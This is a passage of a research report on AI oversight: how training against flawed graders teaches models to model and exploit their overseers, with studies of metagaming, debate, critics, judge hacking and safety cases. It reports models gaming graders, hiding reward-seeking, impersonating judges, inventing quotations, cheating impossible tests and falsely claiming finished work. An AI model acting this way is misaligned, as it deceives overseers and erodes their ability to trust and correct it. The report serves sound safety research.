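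Marks and colleagues also tested biases that the model had not encountered before. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a newly discovered bias toward code blocks, and then asked a question about a different article. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be affected by the report, but the trained model sometimes put an unnecessary code block in its answer. It did this more often than when the article attributed a bias to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it had not merely become more suggestible.

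The model seems to have learned one description of its overseer instead of 47 separate exceptions, as the rough information count in the previous section suggested it might. The results were similar when the researchers held out different sets of five biases.

The researchers also trained a version without the documents. It showed the behaviors that reward models were supposed to like much less often, including those for the new biases. The rewards alone mostly taught it the rewarded behaviors. To generalize as the first model did, it needed to know that the same judge mistakenly favored all of these behaviors. A version trained without the example answers still developed the general policy, though the examples helped the model try the biased behaviors often enough to be rewarded for them.

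Marks and colleagues described every bias explicitly and had the model read the descriptions, whereas a deployed model has to infer its grader's weaknesses from scattered hints. They also chose the outcome in advance and adjusted the training until they got it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to model its overseer from mistaken rewards, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

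The researchers also trained the model to hide what it was doing, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could search samples of the training data, and all three succeeded by finding the documents about reward models. The fourth could only talk to the model, and after more than 70 hours of combined work it had found fewer than 15 percent of the odd behaviors and had not discovered their cause. The researchers acknowledge that the documents may have made the successful teams' task unrealistically easy. If a model had formed its view of the overseer from many sources, there would be no such documents to find.

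### Reasoning about graders during training

Models' written reasoning is another source of evidence. In its March 2026 post on metagaming, OpenAI followed the same stretch of o3's training, which included no training on alignment tasks. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On ability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming more broadly, meaning any reasoning about outside scoring or oversight, increased on both kinds of test.

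In the test about falsifying reports, metagaming became steadily more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase also depended on the consequences of the score. In one test the model learns that a high score will prevent its deployment, and in a variant it learns that a low score will. References to being evaluated grew over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to score low.

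More reasoning about graders did not reliably lead to worse behavior. In a test where the model could give a safety board different answers from those it had given privately, it reasoned more about what the situation might reward as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. The model can also be wrong about what its grader wants. It might correctly recognize an alignment test, conclude that it rewards obedience, and carry out a dangerous instruction it was supposed to refuse.

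Safety training afterward had mixed effects. In the falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of attempts and misbehavior from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In a test built around an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In the test with the threat to deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehavior from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the large drop in the falsification test came from the model learning to behave well for good reasons or only from it no longer writing down bad reasons.

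One critic of the study's transcript readings objects, in an online essay, to its definition of metagaming as reasoning about oversight outside the scenario's narrative. The critic argues that the model sees only text, and that whether grading is part of the scenario depends on what the writer had in mind. Some people who set a task would be uneasy to find the model thinking about how they will grade it, while others would want it to, because this helps it work out what they are asking for. A model that tries to find out which kind of person set the task is already reasoning outside the scenario.

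The critic's main example is a transcript in which o3 puzzles over a question about whether a text is part of its developers' oversight. The question was worded so oddly that the critic also had to look up its source to find the intended answer. One of the study's authors replied that the transcript was meant to show how tangled such reasoning can become, and agreed that the post should have said so.

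The objection to the definition seems right, and it makes the rising counts harder to interpret, since some of the increase may come from a model getting better at interpreting vague prompts. The objection is much weaker against the belief experiments, which measure what the model does and don't require judging whether its reasoning was legitimate. The critic accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants.

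The same critic notes that the models known for chasing scores in tests rarely do so in everyday work. The bad habits that users do encounter tend to be fixed, such as a tiresome phrase that the model keeps using after the user objects. Other people, who leave the same models to program unattended for hours, report frequent cheating. Both accounts could be true if models seek reward mainly in situations that resemble training. In OpenAI's samples from actual use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 percent of recent internal coding conversations and about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in ChatGPT traffic. These figures cover only reasoning that the model wrote down.

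### Awareness that models don't write down

A model can aim its actions at the grader without mentioning graders in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

Developers have begun to look inside models for awareness of a grader, and they report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Højmark and colleagues summarize two of Anthropic's cards from 2026. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of unspoken grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading.

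According to the card for Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could distinguish training environments that were easy to exploit from those that were harder. This distinction grew sharper over training, and unspoken reasoning about graders increased. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader while it worked, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

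The drop in reward suggests that the model was using its representation of the grader to score well, since suppressing knowledge it didn't use should not have lowered its reward. But altering a model's internal activity can also damage its general performance, and a representation of the grader could raise reward without exploiting any mistake, for instance by helping the model see what a task required. Højmark and colleagues describe these as findings about grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

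### Whether mistakes are the cause

All of this evidence supports the claim that training can make a model depend more on its beliefs about the grader. The narrower claim in this report is that overseer mistakes drive the change, but a model could have reason to study its grader even if the grader never made mistakes.

Suppose a task asks for a program that returns a list of customers' names but doesn't say what to do with duplicates. The hidden tests require the program to remove them, which is a sensible reading of the request. A model that considers what the tests probably check will pass more often than one that goes with its first reading. The tests contain no mistake, and a conscientious human programmer might reason the same way. Tasks scored by hidden tests have many unspecified details like this, so a long run of reinforcement learning will repeatedly reward thinking about the grader.

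Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow for a similar reason. They think tracking the grader reliably earns reward under almost any reward scheme, flawed or not. They also included ten ambiguous alignment scenarios among their coding tasks, because they expected models to think more about what is being graded when a situation is unclear.

OpenAI's observations of the o3 run also fit this account. Reasoning about graders increased while the observed rate of successful reward hacking, meaning rewards won by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, stayed very low across the training environments. The low rate does not rule out exploitable mistakes as the cause of the increase, because it includes only the cases that somebody noticed. A grader that favors confident wording rewards a model for tracking that bias, just as a badly written test rewards a model for tracking its flaws, but nobody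 would record a confidently worded answer as a hack.

The opposing evidence comes from Redwood's and Anthropic's models. In both cases the graders had known flaws, and the models earned reward by exploiting them and became more inclined to please graders in general. Redwood's comparison lacked a model trained on sound tests. Anthropic's researchers varied the information the model had about the mistakes and which mistakes they rewarded, but the number rewarded was always 47.

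To settle the question, a study would need to vary the graders' mistakes. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, each with a different grader. Four graders would be systematically wrong on, say, 0, 1, 5 and 20 percent of the tasks, and a fifth would be wrong on 20 percent at random. The researchers would then run the belief experiment on every copy. They could also repeat the study with precise and with vague instructions, to separate the effect of ambiguity from the effect of mistakes.

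If systematic mistakes cause reward-seeking, the gap in favor of the grader should stay near its starting level under the perfect grader and widen as the systematic error rate rises. Random mistakes should have little effect, because a model can't gain by predicting them. If ambiguity is the main cause, the gap should widen even under the perfect grader, at least with vague instructions. Both causes could easily be at work, in which case the study would measure how much each contributes.

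This is a fairly reasonable amount of work. The five graders and two kinds of instructions would give ten trained models, plus the original for comparison. Testing each one on three pairings, three styles and both directions would take 18 finetuned copies per model, or 198 in all, while the o3 study needed 144. Choosing a suitable model is harder. The small models that learned to write fake Python programs probably had no concept of a grader, and a model needs one before its beliefs about the grader can matter. The tasks would also need answers that the researchers can check independently, as in mathematics or well-specified code, but overseers are least likely to be fooled in those areas in practice.

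The result matters most to developers who hope to solve the problem with better overseers. If reward-seeking grows only with the overseer's mistakes, reducing those mistakes would reduce it. If it also grows under a perfect grader, better overseers could still keep a model's answers correct during training, but the model would learn to work out what its grader will reward and would keep doing so on work that is harder to check.

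## How far AI assistance reduces the mistakes that pay

Developers can rarely make an overseer perfect, but on yes/no questions they can remove the reward for exploiting its mistakes while it still makes many of them. Suppose a model can recognize a class of questions that makes up 6 percent of the total, and the overseer is wrong on 90 percent of that class. By the reward-gap formula, a model that gives the answer the overseer expects gains 4.8 percentage points of approval over one that answers correctly. If AI assistance cuts the overseer's error rate on the class to 60 percent, the gain falls to 1.2 points, so removing a third of the mistakes removes three-quarters of the gain. The gain disappears once the error rate falls to 50 percent.

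Graded scores have no such threshold. If a grader's preference for confident wording also adds 4.8 points, and assistance weakens that preference in the same proportions, the model's gain shrinks only as fast as the preference does. The figures in the table come from simple arithmetic, not measurements.

| Overseer's error rate on the class | Gain on yes/no questions | Gain from a graded bias weakened in proportion |
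|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 75% | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 60% | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 45% | 0 | 2.4 points |

Assistance can also make honest work earn more reward than faking on tasks that the model often fails. In the earlier programming example, the model could solve the task 30 percent of the time, and a fake solution got past the overseer 40 percent of the time. If an AI checker let only 20 percent of fakes through, an honest attempt would earn more on average. A more capable model, one that could solve the task 80 percent of the time, would earn more from honest attempts even without the checker.

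This assumes that assistance reduces mistakes evenly across the class. If the assisted overseer is wrong on 95 percent of one half and 25 percent of the other, its average error rate is still 60 percent, but a model that can tell the halves apart gains 2.7 points instead of 1.2. So it matters which mistakes assistance removes, and average accuracy doesn't show that.

### Overseers who know the model is usually right

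In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered hard questions better than either unaided people or the chatbot alone, which looked like a good sign for this kind of oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

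They then ran their own study with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and could question a GPT-3.5 model first. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Half of them also read its arguments for both answers before they began. They got 73 percent right, compared with 69 percent for those who hadn't read the arguments. The model alone got three of the four questions right, or 75 percent.

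Accuracy is a misleading measure here. A person who accepted every answer would also have scored 75 percent, but would have approved every wrong one, which makes her the easiest possible overseer to exploit. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments did better than those who hadn't. This is the study's most encouraging result, since false approvals can happen only on those questions. But the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and the people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall.

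In a second study, which Recchia and colleagues also published in a 2026 conference paper, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Those who received suggestions got 73 percent of the questions right, and the others got 74 percent.

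In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. The suggestions made people slower to accept GPT-4's answer when it was right and made no difference when it was wrong. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly and thought only 39 percent of those suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the truth.

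These were simple kinds of help from models that are now obsolete, and the model that gave the answer also suggested how to check it. Recchia and colleagues say their null results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. Still, any test of AI assistance should compare it with just accepting the model's answer, because assistance is only useful if it does better than that.

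Assistance may work better when the AI doesn't give its opinion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used the people's verdicts on those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest.

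Jain and colleagues then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's work and measured how accurately they judged the same 280 sentences. When people saw only its search results and quotations from sources, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on the sentences it had judged correctly. On the sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0 percent with this material and 61.5 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

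Some people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. They were 86 percent accurate when the fact-checker was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. A persuasive assistant therefore prevents some of a person's mistakes but passes on its own, which a model can exploit if it can predict them.

Combining the fact-checker's confident verdicts with those of people who had seen the quotations gave 91.3 percent accuracy on all the sentences, compared with 89.3 percent when the verdicts came from people without help. In a later round, when people had more practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer helped, and the full output, with the verdict and a confidence score, made people less accurate.

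### Critics and debates

A critic can give the overseer a reason to doubt an answer, which a single assistant often doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how a critic affects each kind of error. A strong model attempted programming problems or abstract puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In some runs, the judge saw the solution and the strong model's defense of it. In others, it also saw comments from another copy of the strong model, which could agree or disagree with the solution.

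For three of the five model pairs, adding the critic cut the judge's false approval rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The drop in false approvals matters most for the reward gap, because on tasks like these a model can gain from a wrong answer only if the judge approves it.

For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, one of these judges had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It had started to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

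Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first comment rather than from further rounds of argument. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish the pattern. Their figures are also averages over all wrong solutions, so if the critic misses one kind, that kind could earn as much reward as before.

Debate between two models in front of a human judge has a similar purpose. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a conversation with a single adviser who argued for one side. The adviser also made some people more confident in judgments that were still wrong.

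In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. Each judge saw only one debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, but barely changed when they had a single adviser instead.

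The debates cut the error rate from about 59 to 42 percent, which is below one half. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the questions, a model that repeated the common false belief would have gained reward before the debate and lost it afterward. But 42 percent is an average, so most judges may still have been wrong on some questions. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debaters hadn't discussed, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

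Debaters can also exploit a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's arguments played on a known bias, and about 62 percent of the judges sided with that debater. Only 13 of the 194 written explanations that the researchers coded alluded to a bias, and the judges who wrote those 13 sided with that debater about as often as the others did. Judges who pointed out a flaw in the reasoning did somewhat better.

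All of these studies concerned whether an answer was right. They don't show whether assistance weakens a grader's preference for length or a confident tone, and the gain from modeling the overseer shrinks most slowly for these preferences.

### When the model outgrows its judge

None of these studies trained the models against the overseers who judged them. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps changing, so an overseer's error rate can start low and rise.

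Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tracked this process at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its grader. The grader could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself, and the model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

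When the grader worked alone, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while its reward kept rising. The model had learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in remarks it added to its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks.

In other runs, the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions. If six of the grader's eight votes favored a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The grader's judgment then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed high. A model trained with a program that checked its answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without the critic and training with the program.

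The runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, and some of the stability may come from slower training. Another experiment suggests that slower training isn't the whole explanation. The researchers weakened the grader by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its judgment deteriorated fastest when it worked alone, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critic. With a critic and a reply, the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached under the stronger grader with a critic but no reply.

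The critic also learned to exploit the grader. When its comments had no length limit, they grew longer, and it won almost every time because the grader favored long text. Word limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Against the weakened grader, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

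Other results suggest that no single form of assistance suits every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The step-by-step method scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with two stronger ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

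Adding more AI judges may not help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges got 89.61 percent right and the best single judge got 89.55 percent, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. Human panels gained more in Carro and colleagues' study, where weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. People's mistakes may overlap less, at least on subjects they know little about.

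Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that measured how often oversight succeeded in four games, including debate, as the overseen model grew stronger relative to its overseer. The success rate fell in all four games, though it was highest in debate at a given difference in strength.

### Tests, proofs and later outcomes

Sometimes a developer can reward a model without asking for anyone's opinion. The answer checker in Kenton and colleagues' experiment produced the most accurate model, and a checker that is always right leaves no reward gap.

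Few tasks have such a checker. Wrong programs can pass flawed test suites, as the patches for SWE-bench Verified showed, so the tests become an overseer with systematic mistakes. Comparing final answers doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement expresses the question she meant to ask. If her mistakes about this are predictable, a model can prove an easier statement instead.

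Kenton and colleagues also found that the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was larger with the answer checker than with the AI grader, though they don't know why. Training on a perfectly accurate signal can therefore still produce behavior that carries over less well to new problems.

The nearest equivalent to a test for advice and plans is to wait and see what happens. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should score a business plan on whether the business survives, and a medical recommendation on how patients do, using measures fixed in advance instead of a rater's satisfaction. Someone still has to choose the measure, and they point out that advice about education could be scored on earnings, independence or how well a community holds together, each of which would reward different advice.

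Kazeev and Phan also describe a way in which scoring by outcomes could itself reward deception. If patients who are too optimistic about a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, a model scored on their health will learn to exaggerate. The overseer judges the outcome correctly, but the patient still ends up with a false belief. They propose making honesty a constraint that no good outcome can outweigh, and testing it by checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities, regardless of whether its patients recover.

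Outcomes are also often too slow for reinforcement learning, and they are noisy, since a sound plan can fail through bad luck. Some harms, such as the fragility of the supply chain in Cotra's example, rarely appear in the results. Training on outcomes can also reward a model for discovering something without rewarding it for telling anyone. So tests and outcomes probably can't replace human or AI overseers on most of the work that worries people, though they can show how often those overseers are wrong on the part that can be checked.

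### When a low error rate is enough

Christiano and colleagues imagined that training an honest reporter might require an error rate as low as one in a billion. Developers could tolerate a far higher rate if no single mistake could do much damage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this kind of argument for the UK AI Security Institute in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

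They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data center with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. Throughout, the company judges the agent's answers and actions by debate and keeps training it on the results. They exclude questions that depend on values, partly because people are likely to be less biased about technical ones.

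Buhl and colleagues, following Christiano, call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. If ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training, then ρ × k must be small compared with everything at stake. For example, if one decision can lose at most $1,000 and the company retrains after every 500 decisions, a model that suddenly starts to misbehave can do at most $500,000 of damage before the next retraining. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions grows at most in proportion to ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time.

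An overseer's signal is never perfect, so Buhl and colleagues also need a limit on how often the agent can be wrong. They expect random mistakes to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones, the same distinction that determines the reward gap. Because nobody can tell where the systematic mistakes are, they assume each remaining error does as much harm as possible, as if the agent had chosen it deliberately.

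The argument then depends on how many bad decisions the agent can make before the reset. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent makes 20,000 decisions in that time and would need at least 100 bad ones to sabotage the research. An error rate of 0.1 percent allows only 20 bad decisions, so the research is safe, but a rate of 1 percent allows 200, and the argument fails. The argument can hold even if the agent models its overseer the whole time, as long as the agent has too few opportunities to do serious harm.

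This seems a reasonable way to reduce the danger without removing every mistake, but it depends heavily on the error rate. In the studies above, overseers with AI assistance were often still wrong on a quarter or more of the questions. Those questions were chosen to be hard, and an overseer's error rate isn't the same as the agent's, so the figures don't refute the argument. But they suggest that nobody has yet shown overseers to be reliable enough to support it.

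A low average could also be misleading if the agent can influence which situations arise, as the software assistant did by hiding its own error messages. Assuming that every error is as harmful as possible accounts for the harm each one does, but not for how often errors occur. Continued training would eventually correct the errors that the overseer notices, but it would reinforce the ones that the overseer approves.

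As a further safeguard, Buhl and colleagues require the finished paper to pass several separate debates. If a false paper has a 10 percent chance of passing each debate and the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is 1 in 100,000. But a false paper that exploits a misconception shared by the judges will pass all five.

The argument also requires that training explores well enough to find the strategies that earn the most reward, so that an agent can't keep a bad habit by never trying the alternative. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee this, and they expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts to secure. They suggest measuring people's errors where the truth is known, as in mathematics, but accept that the results may not carry over to other subjects. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, though they hope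 better techniques will change this. This form of the argument doesn't apply where a single decision could do irreversible harm, because retraining afterward would come too late.

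## Whether the remaining mistakes become subtler

AI assistance removes the mistakes that an overseer can notice with help and leaves the rest. Cotra expected capable models to find and exploit whatever is left. If she is right, each improvement in oversight makes false approvals rarer but harder to discover. A mistake is subtle here if finding it takes more knowledge, time or help than the overseer has.

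### ARC's sequence of overseers

Christiano and colleagues worked through one way this could happen in the SmartVault, where a reporter answers questions about a diamond and the camera may no longer show the truth. In their game, a builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which the same training could produce a dishonest one. The builder's early proposals all try to improve the overseer who labels the training scenes.

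At the start, the overseer watches the footage, and the human simulator matches her labels as well as an honest reporter does.

The builder now has an operator label each scene instead of an observer. The operator is a trusted person who runs the vault by hand and tries to fool the observers before labeling the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. The operator's label is correct because she knows what she did, so a reporter that simulates the observer now gets this scene wrong, while an honest reporter gets it right.

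But the operator can use only tricks that a person could think of, so the breaker describes a reporter that reasons like an observer patient enough to check all 100 weaknesses. Its answers match the operator's labels except when the predictor itself misses the tampering, and an honest reporter would be wrong then too. It will mislead people only when a much stronger AI runs the vault and uses something no person knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that can corrupt a computer's memory.

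The builder then gives the operator AI assistants, which suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain what they find. Once she understands the transistors, she can plan and label break-ins that exploit them. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something can take much less compute than working out an explanation a person can follow. For example, training an AI to predict how a protein folds may take far less compute than training one that can also explain why. ARC wanted honesty to add only a little to the compute used in training, and within that limit the assistants may be unable to teach the operator everything the predictor knows. The next dishonest reporter reasons as well as anyone could with the knowledge the assistants can teach within the limit, and misleads people about anything beyond it.

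In the last version, developers search directly for the change to people's model of the world that would let people predict the footage most accurately, whether or not scientists would ever have discovered it. People then adopt the best model the developers can find. But the most accurate model may have no variable for a diamond or a robber. Its users could predict every frame and still be unable to label whether the diamond is in the room. Someone would have to match the model's variables to familiar objects, and a search for that match could end in another human simulator.

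After each improvement, the remaining tricks take more knowledge to detect, as Cotra expected. The argument shows that better labels don't guarantee an honest reporter. It doesn't estimate how often training would produce a dishonest one, because the breaker wins by describing any situation that could occur, "regardless of how likely that is". Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterward, leaving little time to find another.

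They also assumed that the assistants are honest and explain things as well as they can, because Christiano thought the hardest problems would remain even then. Real assistants might mislead the operator, so the sequence is optimistic in this respect.

The labels in this sequence are always correct, but a real overseer will get a few wrong however much help she has, and those wrong labels will favor a reporter that reasons as she does.

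### Ordinary answers and chosen answers

Developers can measure how often a real grader is wrong by collecting answers, checking them independently and comparing the results with the grader's scores. If the answers come from before the model trained against that grader, the measurement can be badly misleading, because the trained model will produce different answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader has a flaw that appears in 1 percent of ordinary answers. Answers with the flaw score 1.0, and honest work scores 0.8 on average. If the grader has no other flaws, it looks 99 percent accurate, and a developer who checks 100 ordinary answers has about a 37 percent chance of not seeing the flaw. But the model controls what it writes, and might trigger the flaw in 30 percent of its tasks. It would then gain 0.2 on each of those tasks, for a reward gap of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 points,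 compared with 0.2 points at the ordinary rate of 1 percent.

The grader's error rate on ordinary answers is an equally poor guide to progress. Suppose the grader has another flaw with the same scores, which appears in 0.1 percent of ordinary answers but which the model could introduce in a different 20 percent of its tasks. Together, the two flaws give a gap of 10 points. An AI assistant that fixed the more common flaw would cut the grader's error rate on ordinary answers from 1.1 percent to 0.1 percent, but would narrow the gap only to 4 points. An error budget for debate, which allows the judge a fixed share of mistakes, has the same problem because the debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer.

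Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on grade-school math problems, each against an AI judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The strongest judge accepted 16 to 22 percent of wrong answers before training and 47 to 54 percent late in training. The weaker judges accepted 27 to 56 percent before training and 76 to 99 percent late in training. The models' accuracy on new problems stayed about the same under the strongest judge and fell under the weaker ones, in one case from 33 percent to 2 percent.

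The wrong answers accepted as correct looked like ordinary solutions. In one, every step was right until the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Wang compared the kinds of error that three judges from the same family missed and found no sign that stronger judges left subtler mistakes. Of the 40 wrong answers examined for each judge, simple arithmetic slips accounted for 10 with the weakest judge, 12 with the middle one and 9 with the strongest.

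Another of his tests points weakly in the other direction. Wrong answers that fooled the weakest of these judges rarely fooled a judge from another family, but some of those that fooled the two stronger judges did. We would expect this if the mistakes that stronger judges miss are harder to see in general. However, the figures for the strongest judge include some correct answers that the scoring program misread as wrong.

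A model can also learn a broad rule from a few mistaken verdicts, and no average will reveal it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to teach models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point. One model's 750 training questions included 17 about the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Empire. The model answered 12 of them correctly, but an AI judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

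After training, the model refused to name 98 percent of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, though none of those questions had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94 percent of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased them.

The judge gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being correct, but the researchers had set it to accept only answers above 98 percent so that the model would learn to admit uncertainty. Models trained with this kind of judge gave up about as many known answers overall as models trained with equally strict random rejections, so the total would not have alerted anyone. The models were also stricter than their judges. At this setting, one of them refused 62 to 95 percent of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending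 on the judge.

These mistakes were wrongful rejections, which are less dangerous than false approvals. The model only became too cautious about old empires. But the experiment shows that a model's mistakes can be far more widespread than the overseer mistakes that caused them.

### What gets past reviewers

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the general claim that training concentrates mistakes where reviewers are weakest. They consider a plan in which AI agents do an increasing share of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe, and people review the results and combine them into an overall assessment. They argue that this assessment could be convincing but wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

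Much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch".

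The claim that the remaining mistakes become subtler could describe a fairly harmless process or a dangerous one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 pieces of work contain 100 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 95 percent of the obvious mistakes and 10 percent of the subtle ones, so they catch 97 of the 120, or 81 percent. If training removes mistakes at the same rates, 5 obvious and 18 subtle ones are left, and the same reviewers would catch only 28 percent of them. Subtle mistakes now make up more than three-quarters of the total, up from a sixth, even though there are fewer of them. The work is better, but a reviewer who still assumes she catches 81 percent of mistakes will be overconfident.

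The danger is that subtle mistakes become more common, which requires them to earn more reward than the alternatives. This is most likely on tasks the model usually fails, as in the earlier programming example, where it succeeds honestly 30 percent of the time. Suppose a crude fake now passes review 5 percent of the time and a careful fake passes 60 percent. Better reviewers have removed the incentive for crude fakes, but training will still push the model toward careful ones. Training against an imperfect monitor can likewise leave misbehavior that the monitor no longer detects.

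Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models misbehave when they can't succeed honestly. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These figures support the claim that hard tasks lead to bad work, but they don't show that the bad work is getting subtler. The developers detected it, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present.

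They also give reasons unrelated to reward for expecting subtle mistakes. An agent may make errors that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test what the test is for. Reviewers may also have to work faster, because agents can produce far more research than people can. And if ten papers all depend on one mistaken assumption, a reviewer who counts them as separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

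In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these. Physicists once widely believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, and experiments eventually forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on this kind of correction, since people might not discover that they had wrongly judged an AI safe until after they had deployed it.

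### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Panels of AI judges gain little when their members make the same mistakes, and several researchers have measured how far those mistakes overlap.

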